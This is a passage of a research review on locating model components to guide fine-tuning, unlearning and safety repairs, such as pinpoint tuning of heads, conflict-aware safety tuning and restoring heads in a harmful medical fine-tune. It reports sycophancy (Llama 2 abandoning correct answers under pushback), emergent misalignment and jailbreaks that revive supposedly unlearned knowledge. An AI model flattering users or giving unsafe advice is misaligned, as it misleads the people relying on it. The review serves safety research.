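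The email addresses and licence numbers planted in LACUNA are more like random strings than stories, so they may be easier to remove than a model's knowledge of virology, which shares much with the rest of biology. Chang and colleagues found similar overlap between passages of real text that models had memorized in pretraining. When they switched off half a per cent of the neurons in Pythia 6.9B, chosen with a learned mask, the model forgot 58 per cent of the tokens in the target passage on average, but every method they tested also damaged other memorized passages.

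Routing doesn't guarantee a clean separation. Ghosal and colleagues also confined repeated stories to designated neurons and all other stories to the remaining neurons. As training went on, deleting the designated neurons increasingly worsened the model's predictions on new stories. The two groups of neurons had adapted to each other, because both were active whenever the model made a prediction. Shilov and colleagues try to prevent this by switching off the designated region while the model trains on some of the other text.

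These differences make LACUNA's positive result harder to generalize. They affect Lee and colleagues' null result less, because if knowing the exact location doesn't help to edit knowledge confined to a tenth of the value vectors, it seems even less likely to help with knowledge spread more widely. But that experiment's planted and random sets were both scattered over all the layers, so they differed in which neurons they contained but not in depth or in their role in the computation. If ordinary training stores facts at a particular stage, such as the lookup MLPs, editing that stage could work better, and a comparison between two scattered sets would not show it.

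## Studies that follow which parts training changes

A causal score describes a model at one point in training. If an engineer ranks the components by this score and trains only the top few, the ranking starts to go out of date with the first update, because training changes the weights it was computed from. This does little harm if the same components remain responsible for the behaviour, but if that changes, the engineer may have frozen components that the finished model would have used.

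### Circuits during fine-tuning

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, followed the circuits of Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B through fine-tuning on 15 datasets, ranging from arithmetic to factual questions. In most runs, the model trained on both a target task and a second task, such as OpenBookQA's science questions, to preserve its other abilities. Fine-tuning could change all the weights. The researchers extracted the target task's circuit at 20 points in each of ten passes through the data. Each circuit component was a single weight matrix, such as the query matrix of one attention head.

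Every connection between two components has a causal effect $I$, which is how much the output logits change when the experimenters patch that connection. *Circuit distance* adds up the changes in these effects between the original weights $\theta_0$ and the current weights $\theta_t$:

$$\text{distance} = \sum_{i \to j} \big|\, I_{i \to j}(\theta_0) - I_{i \to j}(\theta_t) \,\big| .$$

If one connection's effect falls from 0.8 to 0.3 and another's rises from 0.1 to 0.7, the distance is 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1. *Circuit stability* compares circuits at a single point in training. The researchers draw two random samples, each containing a fifth of the task's examples, extract a circuit from each, and correlate the two rankings of connections. A value near 1 means that the model uses the same connections for different examples.

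The table gives both measures for Mistral-7B after fine-tuning, with distances in the study's units. The last three rows use only examples that the model answered correctly before training.

| Target task | Distance, attention | Distance, MLPs | Stability, attention | Stability, MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 1.65 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Reversing a list | 1.54 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
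| Facts (FEVER) | 1.15 | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Facts (zsRE) | 1.20 | 0.41 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Sentiment, already correct | 1.05 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Resolving references, already correct | 1.06 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Choosing "he" or "she", already correct | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

Attention circuits changed more than MLP circuits in every row except the last. They changed most on tasks that depend on copying or rearranging text, which Chen and colleagues call skills, and less on factual tasks. Circuits also changed on examples the model had already mastered, but accuracy on those examples fell by between 2.7 and 6.9 points, so some of the change may be damage rather than a move to new components. Circuits changed more when the model was trained on more tasks at once. With the repeated-sequence task as the target, the attention distance rose from 1.43 with no other tasks to 1.85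 with ten others.

Circuit distance is an imperfect measure of movement. If fine-tuning makes a model more confident and doubles every connection's effect, the distance is large even though the connections' relative importance is unchanged. Chen and colleagues scale the distances by the range of the effects, but this may not remove the problem.

Sampling noise also adds to the distance. Two estimates of an unchanged model's circuit would differ somewhat, but the distance at the start of training is zero by definition, so the results don't show how large this difference is. Stability is lower for attention, which suggests that its effects are harder to estimate and that noise inflates its distance more.

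The comparison between attention and MLPs is also difficult because the distance, as defined, is a sum with no correction for the number of connections. Mistral-7B has 32 layers, so counting two MLP matrices per layer gives 64 MLP components, while the study's circuit sizes imply about 4,000 components in all. The total change could therefore be smaller for MLPs even if the average MLP connection changed more. The study gives good evidence that circuits change during fine-tuning, but weaker evidence that MLPs are the stable part.

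### Freezing everything outside the original circuit

Chen and colleagues tested whether an outdated circuit can still guide training. They selected 800 components from the original model's circuit and fine-tuned only those. They compared this with training all the weights, and with training 800 random components that had the same ratio of attention to MLP matrices. Training either set of 800 gave better accuracy than training all the weights, but the circuit components were not substantially better than the random ones.

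Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison on arithmetic with nine sizes of selection, from 500 to 4,000 components. Accuracy ranged from 0.71 to 0.76 with the circuit and from 0.72 to 0.75 with random components. They report that the circuit does better at 3,000 to 3,500 components, but at that size it includes nearly 80 per cent of the model, and the differences are only one or two percentage points. Accuracy on OpenBookQA, where each question has four options, stayed between 0.24 and 0.27. This is about what guessing would give, so these runs can't show whether either selection protects other abilities.

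Many earlier studies reported large gains from localization. Chen and colleagues attribute the conflict to differences between tasks. They argue that editing and unlearning mostly concern facts, that MLPs store facts, and that MLP circuits barely change during training, so an old localization happens to remain valid. To test this, they had models unlearn either the biology questions of WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, or the skill of continuing a repeated sequence.

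| Unlearned | Parts trained | Wrong answers on the unlearned task | Correct answers on OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | All | 68.5% | 46.7% |
| Biology | Random | 71.6% | 44.1% |
| Biology | Circuit | 73.6% | 45.7% |
| Repeated sequences | All | 87.3% | 32.4% |
| Repeated sequences | Random | 95.2% | 35.9% |
| Repeated sequences | Circuit | 95.5% | 36.7% |

The circuit beat random components by 2.0 points on forgetting and 1.6 on retention for biology, and by 0.3 and 0.8 points for repeated sequences. The differences are in the predicted direction but small, and one task of each kind can't establish a general rule about knowledge and skills.

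Other results don't fit the explanation well. Lee and colleagues planted facts in known MLP weights and still found no benefit from targeting those weights when unlearning the facts. Hase and colleagues edited facts in MLPs and found that causal tracing hardly predicted whether the edits succeeded. Yin and colleagues, however, gained a few points by choosing attention heads, even though localization should go out of date soonest there. How far a circuit moves may affect whether localization helps, but it can't be the only factor.

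A more direct test of the timing problem is to locate the circuit after fine-tuning, then return to the original weights and train only the components in that later circuit. Chen and colleagues did this for arithmetic and report substantial gains on both the target task and OpenBookQA. The procedure is not practical, because it requires a model that has already been fine-tuned, but the result suggests that the original circuit failed at least partly because it was out of date.

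They also report that circuits move less when gradients guide the choice of components. On arithmetic, a circuit found by attribution patching moved a distance of 1.27, while one found with a learned mask moved 1.55. The circuit that moved less was no more accurate, at 0.73 against 0.74. On the pronoun task, however, the attribution patching circuit was more accurate, at 0.91 against 0.84.

### Predicting the later circuit

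If the later circuit is the useful one, the obvious next step is to predict it. *Beyond Static Interpretability* tries this with a short trial run, which fine-tunes the model on 1 per cent of the data for a single pass at a hundredth of the normal learning rate. Let $\Delta$ be the resulting change in the weights, $A(\theta)$ a component's attribution-patching score in a model with weights $\theta$, and $S(\theta)$ the gradient of that score with respect to the weights. The predicted score after full training is

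$$A(\theta_{\text{final}}) \approx A(\theta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\,S(\theta) + S(\theta + K\Delta)\,\big] \cdot K\Delta .$$

The number $K$ sets how much further full training will go in the direction of the trial run. The method averages the result over ten random values of $K$, usually between 10 and 80 for tasks the model cannot yet do and below 10 for tasks it can mostly do.

Even for the top-ranked components, the second term was at least ten times as large as the first. The ranking therefore depends almost entirely on how training is expected to change the causal scores, and very little on the present model's scores.

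The researchers compared the 50 highest-ranked components with the top 50 in a fully fine-tuned Mistral-7B. The table shows the percentage of components that appear in both lists when the ranking uses scores from the original model, scores from the model after the trial run, or predicted scores.

| Task | Original model | After the trial run | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 22 | 18 | 28 |
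| Choosing "he" or "she" | 18 | 22 | 36 |
| Completing a sentence with the right name | 20 | 22 | 32 |
| Naming a function's next parameter | 24 | 22 | 28 |

By chance, the overlap would be only one or two per cent. The original model's circuit therefore gives some information about the later one. The prediction gives more, but still misses about two thirds of the top 50. These figures also support Chen and colleagues' claim that circuits change, and unlike circuit distance, they are not affected by overall scale.

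Some of the mismatch may come from unstable estimates rather than real changes in the circuit, since repeated circuit searches on one model can disagree. The overlap between the circuits of two models fully fine-tuned from different random seeds would be a useful reference. If that overlap were 40 per cent, a prediction with 36 per cent overlap would be nearly as good as possible.

The figures may also overstate how well the method works. The researchers found the suitable range of $K$ by checking which values gave the most overlap with the fully fine-tuned model, which is also the standard of comparison. In practice, nobody would have that model yet. The researchers also trained a small network to choose $K$ from the model's activations, but its training target was again the overlap with a fully fine-tuned model.

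The prediction did help training. In one set of experiments, the researchers trained the top fifth of individual weights and froze the others. In another, they used LoRA on every matrix and gave matrices higher in the ranking a higher LoRA rank, with an average of 8. The random control assigned the same distribution of LoRA ranks to matrices at random. Accuracies are in per cent.

| Source of the ranking | Logic, single weights | Arithmetic, single weights | Logic, LoRA | Arithmetic, LoRA |
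|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (train everything equally) | 69.3 | 15.7 | 99.7 | 71.8 |
| Random | 88.3 | 43.8 | 99.6 | 76.4 |
| Original model | 87.5 | 55.8 | 99.8 | 83.5 |
| After the trial run | 92.8 | 87.2 | 100.0 | 99.6 |
| Predicted | 98.5 | 98.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

On arithmetic, the ranking from the original model was better than a random one, and the ranking from the predicted model was much better still. On logic, the ranking from the original model was no better than random. On ordinary language tasks, all the strategies scored within a few points of each other.

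The arithmetic results depend on how well the training worked overall. The questions have seven options, so guessing gives 14.3 per cent, and a model with all its weights trained reached only 15.7 per cent. A model with seven billion weights can learn two-digit addition, so the failure points to a bad training setup. All the runs also used the same learning rate, and part of the predicted ranking's advantage may be that it works better at that rate. A separate learning-rate search for each row would show how much of the advantage remains.

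The trial run alone gives most of the full method's improvement. With LoRA, scores taken directly from the slightly trained model gave 99.6 per cent on arithmetic, almost as good as the full method. On the four tasks in the overlap table, however, these scores resembled the final circuit no more closely than the original scores did. The two comparisons use different tasks, so they don't contradict each other, but they give a reason to doubt that overlap with the final circuit makes a selection easy to train. On harder arithmetic, with more digits or more steps, the trial-run scores did worse than the predicted scores.

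The comparison also leaves out a simpler alternative. Because $S$ is the gradient of $A$, the correction in the formula approximates $A(\theta + K\Delta) - A(\theta)$. An experimenter could instead extend the weight change by a factor of $K$ and run attribution patching on the resulting model. This would need no second derivatives, and it would show whether the formula adds anything beyond the extrapolated weights.

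### Which changed parts carry the effect

*Specialist Mediators* (Asiaee, 2026) examines a finished fine-tune to find which of the changed components carry its effect. Asiaee runs the base model and the fine-tuned model on the same input, copies the activations of a few components from the fine-tuned model into the base model, and measures how much of the improvement this reproduces. Sun and colleagues moved weights between two such models, whereas Asiaee moves activations, so a component can score highly just because it passes on a change made earlier in the network.

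Asiaee first tested small transformers in which fine-tuning could change only three known heads. Those three heads showed the largest changes in activity. Asiaee then added decoys, heads whose activity also changed strongly but whose output weights were very small. The overlap between the heads with the largest changes and the true ones, measured as the number of shared heads divided by the number in either set, fell from 1.00 to 0.48. Selecting heads one after another by patching gave an overlap of 0.80. A large internal change is therefore a poor guide to which heads matter if later weights greatly reduce its effect.

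The main experiments fine-tuned all the weights of Pythia-410M, which has 384 attention heads and 24 MLPs, on 1,024 examples from one of three question sets. Fine-tuning raised the average log-probability of the reference answer's tokens, including the end-of-text token. The table shows the share of this gain recovered by patching the highest-ranked components. In some rows, the patched model did slightly better than the fine-tuned one.

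| Model and questions | Top 3 | Top 5 | Top 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M, school mathematics (GSM8K) | 22% | 34% | 69% |
| 410M, general knowledge (MMLU) | 74% | 93% | 98% |
| 410M, biomedical research (PubMedQA) | 92% | 103% | 102% |
| 1.4B, biomedical research (PubMedQA) | 76% | 94% | 107% |

In the larger model, patching the three components whose activations had changed most made the base model worse, by an amount equal to 80 per cent of the improvement. Patching three random components recovered 3.5 per cent of the improvement.

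The fine-tuned model had mainly learned to stop after its answer, so these numbers are not strong evidence that fine-tuning puts a new ability in a handful of places. The end marker alone accounted for 89 per cent of the improvement on MMLU and about 62 per cent on PubMedQA in the smaller model. The fine-tuned model's accuracy on MMLU was 23.9 per cent, with 25 expected from guessing, and it answered "yes" to 99.7 per cent of the PubMedQA questions. GSM8K was the only benchmark where the improvement mostly concerned the content of the answers. The marker accounted for 6 per cent of the improvement there, and the effect was spread over many more components. Accuracy stayed below 4 per cent, however, so even this improvement is largely a matter of writing solutions in the expected style.

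Asiaee separates the question of where the effect flows from the question of where to train, and proves a bound that connects them. An adapter is a small set of trained weights, such as a LoRA correction, added to a frozen model. If $R$ is the average loss on the task, then some adapter near the chosen components satisfies

$$R(\text{adapter}) \le R(\text{fine-tuned}) + L\,(\delta + \varepsilon).$$

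Here $\delta$ is the average distance between the outputs of the patched model and the fine-tuned one, $\varepsilon$ is the distance between the outputs of the adapter and the patched model, and $L$ is a constant that depends on the loss. Good localization makes $\delta$ small but doesn't reduce $\varepsilon$, which depends on whether the trainable weights can produce the activations that the experimenter inserted directly. The bound shows how the parts that cause a behaviour can differ from the parts that are easiest to train, but the experiments don't measure either distance, so it can't be used to estimate how large the difference is in these models.

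To measure trainability, Asiaee trained LoRA adapters on different sets of layers in Pythia-410M, keeping the number of trainable weights equal within each comparison. The losses below are averages over nine combinations of rank and number of layers, and lower is better.

| Layers trained | GSM8K | MMLU | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by patching | 1.310 | 0.727 | 1.178 |
| Random | 1.278 | 0.730 | 1.192 |
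| Largest weight change in the full fine-tune | 1.278 | 0.739 | 1.226 |
| All, at a lower rank | 1.227 | 0.727 | 1.296 |

The layers chosen by patching gave the worst result on GSM8K, the one task where the improvement was mostly in the text of the answer. On the other two tasks, they beat random layers by less than the variation between seeds. The choice of layers should matter more when only one to three are trained, but even then the results did not clearly differ from those with random layers.

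The layers whose weights changed most in the full fine-tune were also not the ones that patching selected. When each method picked six of the 24 layers, the typical overlap, measured as before, was 0.09, compared with an average of 0.15 for two random sets.

This compares the adapters fairly but is a flawed test of the localization. Asiaee chose the layers by their best attention heads, although MLPs took three to five of the top five places when each component was scored alone. Layers chosen by the full ranking might have done better. LoRA also trained every matrix in a chosen layer, not just the component for which the layer was chosen. On PubMedQA, an adapter confined to the best head in each of 18 layers had an average loss of 1.01, compared with 1.29 for one that trained every matrix in those layers, but the difference was zero for one of the three seeds.

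### What unlearning leaves in place

Unlearning can show the opposite case, where training removes a behaviour but hardly changes the weights behind it. In *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for MLP value vectors that each promote words on a single theme, which they call concept vectors. Multiplying a value vector by the model's output matrix gives a score for every token. For one concept vector in Llama 2, the highest-scoring tokens included pieces of "Harry", "Potter", "Hogwarts" and "wand".

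The two models, Llama 2 7B and OLMo 7B, each have 352,256 value vectors. The researchers discarded the 30 per cent with the weakest average scores in each layer, had GPT-4 rate how clearly the top tokens of the remaining vectors expressed a concept, and reviewed the best candidates by hand. They then tested causality by adding random noise to one vector at a time, and kept a vector only if the noise changed the model's answers about its own concept but left answers about five other concepts much the same. 285 of the 375 candidates passed.

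They next had the models unlearn these concepts with several standard methods and compared the vectors before and after. For Llama 2, the cosine similarity was 0.999 after each of gradient ascent (which raises the loss on the unwanted text), gradient difference (which also lowers the loss on other text), DPO and NPO. The sets of top tokens had overlaps of 0.983 to 0.988. But the answers changed. After gradient ascent, answers about the target concept scored 0.347 for similarity to the original answers on a scale from 0 to 1. Answers about other concepts scored 0.377, which means that much of the change was not specific to the target concept.

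When Hong and colleagues damaged the concept vectors directly, the associated knowledge disappeared and the models became less vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's restrictions. In the unlearned models, successful jailbreaks made the concept vectors more active again. This supports the view that unlearning mostly suppresses the use of stored information. Hase and colleagues suspected that editing facts overrides stored information, which would produce the same pattern.

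A similarity of 0.999 doesn't by itself show that unlearning changed these vectors less than others. Light fine-tuning changes every vector a little, and many small changes elsewhere can add up to a large effect on the output. To test whether these vectors changed less, one would have to compare them with other value vectors in the same layers.

The choice of concepts also favours ablation, because Hong and colleagues deliberately kept only concepts with a vector whose damage disrupts the model's answers. They point out that a vector may hold only part of the model's information about a concept, and that many concepts may have no such vector. They argue that, for the selected concepts, real erasure requires at least changing the vector. The results show that standard training objectives barely change some causally important weights, but they do not show that training only those weights would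 find the change that ablation makes by hand.

### Pretraining that separates the parts

Developers might instead arrange training so that a behaviour has its own parts of the model before anyone needs to change that behaviour, as gradient routing does. Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, changed only the order of the training data.

One study trained two-layer transformers on two conflicting tasks. Each input showed four short strings, each with an answer, followed by a fifth string without one. In some inputs the answer was the string's first symbol, and in others the last, so the model had to infer the rule from the examples. In *balanced* training, the two tasks were equally common throughout. In *imbalanced* training, copying the last symbol made up 90 per cent of the data at first, and its share fell gradually to 50 per cent.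 All 100 models with imbalanced training learned to apply both rules to new strings, compared with 22 of the 100 with balanced training.

The researchers then fine-tuned the successful models to refuse one task and still perform the other. Models with balanced training also began to refuse the task they were supposed to keep performing, especially early in fine-tuning. This happened much less in models with imbalanced training, whichever task they had to refuse.

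Ablation suggests why. The table gives accuracy after the researchers replaced the output of the second layer's attention block with its average.

| Pretraining | Copy the first symbol | Copy the last symbol |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 51.9% | 42.9% |
| Imbalanced | 2.1% | 99.1% |

A model that copies the first or last symbol at random would be right about half the time. After balanced training, the ablated models were right about that often, so they could no longer tell which rule applied. After imbalanced training, they almost always copied the last symbol, as if this were a default that the attention block overrides when the examples show that the first symbol should be copied. Bruijns and colleagues describe the two tasks as having separate circuits, but the ablation result fits a default with an exception at least as well.

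Activation patching confirmed that the tasks used different paths. In models with balanced training, restoring the input to the second layer's keys recovered performance on both tasks, while restoring the MLP did not recover it on either. In models with imbalanced training, the keys mattered most for copying the first symbol and the MLP mattered most for copying the last, with some overlap.

After the refusal training, the researchers patched the models again and found that, in both groups, refusal relied on the components that had been most important for the original tasks. With balanced training, this was the shared path through the keys, which explains why learning to refuse one task affected the other. In these small models, a causal score taken before fine-tuning would therefore have been a good guide to where the change would happen.

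The 22 balanced models in the refusal test are an unusual minority, and they may differ from the imbalanced models in ways other than how separate their circuits are. Bruijns and colleagues partly address this problem by varying the training settings. Across these settings, models with more specialized circuits showed less unwanted refusal, including in the rare cases where balanced training had produced such circuits. The advantage also held in models with four layers, and the researchers report similar benefits in a larger task with an artificial language, where the model first saw mostly sentences that obeyed a set of rules.

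None of this shows that data order would have the same effect in a large language model, whose training text mixes thousands of skills. To decide what the model should see first, developers would also have to know before pretraining which behaviour they might later want to suppress, and be able to recognize it in the data.

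## Repairs to safety behaviour that rely on locating its parts

Developers usually discover unwanted behaviour after training, when it is too late to give the behaviour its own parts. To repair only part of the finished model, they have to choose which part. Published repairs differ in how this part is chosen and how thoroughly the result is tested.

### Training the heads behind an apology

An early example concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. In *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked chat models a question and then objected, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Llama 2 13B almost always apologized, and it gave up 81 per cent of its correct answers.

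The researchers chose heads with a causal test called path patching, which replaces one head's activity with its activity on a prompt where the user agrees, while every other component keeps its original activity. Each head's score therefore measures only its direct effect on the choice between "Apologies" and "Yes". Removing the top-ranked heads cumulatively lowered the rate of apologies from 100 to 18 per cent. The researchers then trained only the top 64 of the model's 1,600 heads, a method they call pinpoint tuning. The table gives percentages for Llama 2 13B.

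| Weights trained | Stands by its answer | Keeps a correct answer | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 18.9 | 33.9 |
| All | 61.6 | 84.1 | 25.3 |
| LoRA on the whole network | 70.0 | 79.7 | 37.9 |
| 64 random heads | 60.1 | 74.1 | – |
| 64 located heads | 71.9 | 86.7 | 35.5 |

Training random heads produced more than 80 per cent of the improvement that training the located heads did on both measures of sycophancy. Training the located heads did about 12 points better on each, and the standard deviation over five random sets was 7.4 points on the first measure and 4.7 on the second. Locating the heads probably helped, but much less than the training itself. The mathematics score doesn't count in favour of the located heads, because LoRA preserved it slightly better without locating anything.

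Chen, Huang and colleagues also argue for localization using a method that keeps a random 1.3 per cent of the weight changes made by full training. This method damaged the model's performance in mathematics almost as much as full training did. But it multiplies the remaining changes by about 78 to make up for the missing ones, so it roughly imitates full training and doesn't show what happens when only random weights are trained.

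The repair hardly carried over to another form of sycophancy. On survey questions where the user states an opinion first, the model agreed with the user 83.5 per cent of the time before pinpoint tuning and 81.3 per cent afterwards. Full training lowered the rate only slightly more, to 80.7 per cent, so the poor carry-over is more likely due to the narrow training data than to the choice of heads.

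Chen, Huang and colleagues repeated path patching after training. The five heads that previously had the largest effects lost much of their effect, and one fell from 3.77 to 0.64 per cent. This confirms that training changed the chosen heads. A repair could still fail if other heads took over, and a score limited to direct effects would miss heads that act through later components. Nadaf's reward models are an example of how much direct contributions and patching effects can differ. In experiments by Guo and colleagues, edits to parts chosen for their effect on the output failed when the question format changed.

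Later work on sycophancy moved from attention heads to neurons. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) uses a probe to score the neurons, then trains only the highest-scoring ones. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) finds ten neurons in Qwen3-4B and doubles their activity without training. The model then corrected false premises on 88 per cent of the 16 prompts used to find the neurons, up from 56 per cent, and on 72 per cent of 50 new prompts, up from 44 per cent. Its score on 200 TruthfulQA questions rose from 49 to 63 per cent, half the gain on the new prompts.

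### Choosing heads that safety training can change cheaply

Safety training often costs a model some of its general ability. Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*, try to reduce this cost with Conflict-Aware Sparse Tuning (CAST), which uses gradients and ablation together. For each attention head $h$ they compute

$$C(h) = \frac{1 - \cos\big(g_{\text{safe}}(h),\, g_{\text{util}}(h)\big)}{2} \cdot \exp\big(\tilde H_{\text{util}}(h) - \tilde H_{\text{safe}}(h)\big).$$

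The first factor compares two gradients, one from a loss on refusals of harmful requests and one from a loss on correct MMLU answers. It is 0 if they point the same way and 1 if they are opposed. The second factor uses two rankings of the heads, each scaled from 0 to 1. $\tilde H_{\text{util}}$ ranks heads by how much removing them changes MMLU accuracy, and $\tilde H_{\text{safe}}$ ranks them by how much removing them changes the refusal rate. A head gets a high score if safety training pushes it in a direction that harms general ability and general ability depends on it.

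This score avoids one weakness of the gradient norm because the cosine ignores the gradients' length. Multiplying a head's query matrix by a constant and dividing its key matrix by the same constant does not change the cosine.

Cai and colleagues sorted the heads of three chat models by this score and divided them into quarters. They then gave each quarter the same safety training, changing only the query matrices. Each cell of the table gives average general ability, then the average percentage of harmful requests that the model resisted. The last two rows use only one factor of the score.

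| Heads trained | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.1 / 67.2 | 76.9 / 57.3 | 35.5 / 50.1 |
| All | 36.8 / 90.6 | 49.9 / 88.7 | 26.1 / 73.0 |
| Random quarter | 57.8 / 94.4 | 70.5 / 78.6 | 30.9 / 66.1 |
| Highest conflict | 56.0 / 91.8 | 54.8 / 77.3 | 19.3 / 70.2 |
| Lowest conflict | 61.3 / 92.6 | 73.3 / 81.5 | 32.5 / 65.1 |
| Lowest by gradients alone | 60.5 / 94.5 | 73.8 / 76.4 | 33.1 / 68.0 |
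| Lowest by ablation alone | 60.2 / 94.1 | 53.6 / 80.1 | 32.6 / 65.1 |

Training only the quarter of heads with the lowest conflict scores preserved far more general ability than training all the heads. Training a random quarter gave 74 to 88 per cent of this benefit, depending on the model. Compared with a random quarter, choosing heads by score added 1.7 to 3.5 points of general ability, and safety was slightly lower in two models and higher in the third.

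Averaged over the three models, the gradient factor alone did about as well as the full score, with 55.8 for general ability and 79.6 for safety, compared with 55.7 and 79.8. Cai and colleagues defend the combined score because it predicts the damage from training each quarter more consistently, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.95. But each correlation is calculated from only four points, so it has to exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant.

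The printed formula may also differ from the one used to compute the scores. From the highest quarter of heads to the lowest, the reported averages of the second factor are about 2.4, 1.9, 1.5 and 1.1 in every model. If the factor depended on the difference between two rankings, it should be below 1 for about half of the heads. The averages instead match the exponential of a single ranking, so it is unclear how the safety ablation entered the score.

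The ranking also depends on the calibration data. When Cai and colleagues used 100 school mathematics problems instead of MMLU questions, the lowest-scoring quarter of heads was no longer the best to train for general ability. They attribute this to redundancy, because removing one head at a time can miss heads that reasoning depends on jointly. With 100 MMLU questions, training the lowest-scoring quarter in Qwen gave the best general ability, but it beat the highest-scoring quarter by less than a point (74.7 against 73.9). Training the highest-scoring quarter gave a much safer model (84.6 against 75.8), so an engineer might well prefer those heads even though the method is designed to avoid them.

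Some of the drop in ability may come from a changed habit rather than damage. After full safety training, Qwen's MMLU score was almost unchanged, but its school mathematics score fell from 91.0 to 24.2. Cai and colleagues show models given full safety training answering at once where the original models worked through the steps. The optimizer PCGrad also recovers much of the loss, without selecting heads, by removing the part of each update that opposes the gradient for general ability. Applied to all the heads, it gave general scores of 59.7, 74.1 and 38.6 for the three models in the table's order. These scores are similar to CAST's or better, but the models were 3 to 6 points less safe.

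CAST looks for heads that safety training can change without much harm, not for the heads that cause unsafe answers. This is closer to what an engineer needs to know than the result of ablation or a gradient norm, but it means that CAST's success is weak evidence about where unsafe behaviour arises. The safety gains extended to two sets of jailbreaks outside the training data, but Cai and colleagues ran no relearning test and warn that the conflicts may move during long training. They also report gains with DPO, although six of the seven DPO scores for Mistral are identical to those from ordinary fine-tuning, which suggests a copying error.

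*ALPS* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) chooses attention heads by how much an earlier fine-tune changed them in total. It multiplies each head's query, key and value matrices together, turns the entries into a probability distribution, and measures the distance between the distributions before and after fine-tuning. It then returns to the original model and fine-tunes it, training only the 10 per cent of heads that changed most and the parts of the network outside attention. It does not test whether the chosen heads cause the model's behaviour.

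The "alignment" in the paper's title means adapting a model to dialogue, mathematics or programming, and the experiments include no safety test. Across three Llama models, training the chosen heads gave scores 1.0 to 2.0 points higher than training random ones, and the advantage was 0.7 to 3.2 points on new training datasets. But choosing heads by how far their weights had moved in plain Euclidean distance was no better than choosing at random in the two larger models (38.5 against 39.7, and 50.3 against 50.4). Asiaee also found no clear benefit from training the layers whose weights had changed most. How far a part moved in one training run is therefore a weak guide to which parts to train in the next, at least without a more selective measure of the change.

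### Restoring 17 heads after a harmful fine-tune

In an exploratory experiment from August 2026, a researcher ran a version of Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned to give bad medical advice alongside the original model on the same questions, and copied activity from the original into parts of the harmful one. The researcher searched 784 attention heads and 224 slices of MLPs, testing promising parts one at a time and then combining them into a set. Each new part was kept only if the medical answers improved and the score on a science test stayed within a fixed limit. The final set contained 17 heads in layers 12 to 19.

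The table shows how an AI judge, which didn't know the source of each answer, rated the answers to 36 new medical questions.

| Model | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| Harmful fine-tune | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| Fine-tune with 17 heads restored | 27 | 8 | 1 |
| Fine-tune with three safe examples in the prompt | 23 | 4 | 9 |
| Fine-tune with one direction removed | 10 | 8 | 18 |

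This repair is striking, but it comes from one model and a small test. In a version of Llama 3.1 8B with the same kind of harmful training, a similar search raised the number of safe answers from 3 to 19 out of 30, after the researcher loosened the limit on the science test.

The comparison with random parts is incomplete because the judge didn't rate written answers from the repair that used them. On multiple-choice questions, the 17 chosen heads moved the margin between safe and unsafe options by 8.0 logits, compared with 1.5 for 17 random parts. The chosen heads also raised the margin on unrelated science questions by 4.3 logits, compared with 0.2 for the random parts, so not all of the improvement was specific to medicine.

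Multiple-choice scores were a poor substitute for written answers. Adding the direction associated with bad advice to the original model reduced its multiple-choice safety margin from 25.1 logits to −0.2, but the model still wrote 9 safe answers out of 15, compared with 14 before the change and 12 after adding a random direction of the same size.

The repair doesn't show that fine-tuning put the bad advice in those heads. The activity copied into a head reflects everything the original model computed in earlier layers, so the heads may only be a convenient place to insert the results of that computation. Wang and Veitch's successful edits to random heads are another reason for caution. The method also needs both models in memory, and the researcher has not yet turned it into a change of weights.

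Parts that the fine-tune changed more had a slight tendency to affect the answers less (a correlation of −0.17). This fits the wider gap between training changes and causal effects, but the account of the experiment is hard to follow. It describes a fine-tune that trained only MLP matrices and a search that first kept the 200 most-changed parts, yet the search ended with only attention heads. The correlation needs a clearer replication before anyone relies on it.

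The same researcher compared probes with causal tests for personality traits. A probe for sycophancy separated the two conditions best at layer 21. The researcher also removed whole attention blocks and MLPs and measured how much more this damaged sycophancy than a control task. The extra damage was concentrated in earlier layers. The researcher puts the gap at about six layers, but its size depends on which component counts as the location. The attention block with the largest effect was in layer 14, while the largest effect overall came from the MLP in layer 18. In either case, anyone who protected or edited layer 21 because of the probe would have chosen the wrong layer.

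Removing 12 small parts found by a causal search lowered sycophantic choices from 97 to 78 per cent, while the other traits and the control changed by 3 points or less. A larger removal aimed at three agreeable traits at once unexpectedly raised choices associated with psychopathy from 9 to 35 per cent, a change that a test limited to the targeted traits would have missed. These results come from forced choices by one model on about 150 questions.

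### From features that differ to features that contribute

Heads and neurons often take part in many unrelated behaviours. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that approximates a model's activity as a sum of simpler directions, called latents, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers at OpenAI used latents to study emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad data, such as inaccurate health information, makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions too. They picked the latents whose activity differed most between the original and the fine-tuned model, then tested them by steering the model with them.

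The trouble is that a latent can change a great deal without affecting the unwanted answer. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, therefore score each latent by its estimated contribution to the answer itself. If $a$ is the model's activity at a token, $\bar a$ its average over many texts, $d_i$ the latent's direction and $g$ the gradient of the loss on the answer, the score is

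$$\delta_i = -\,(g \cdot d_i)\,\big((a - \bar a)\cdot d_i\big).$$

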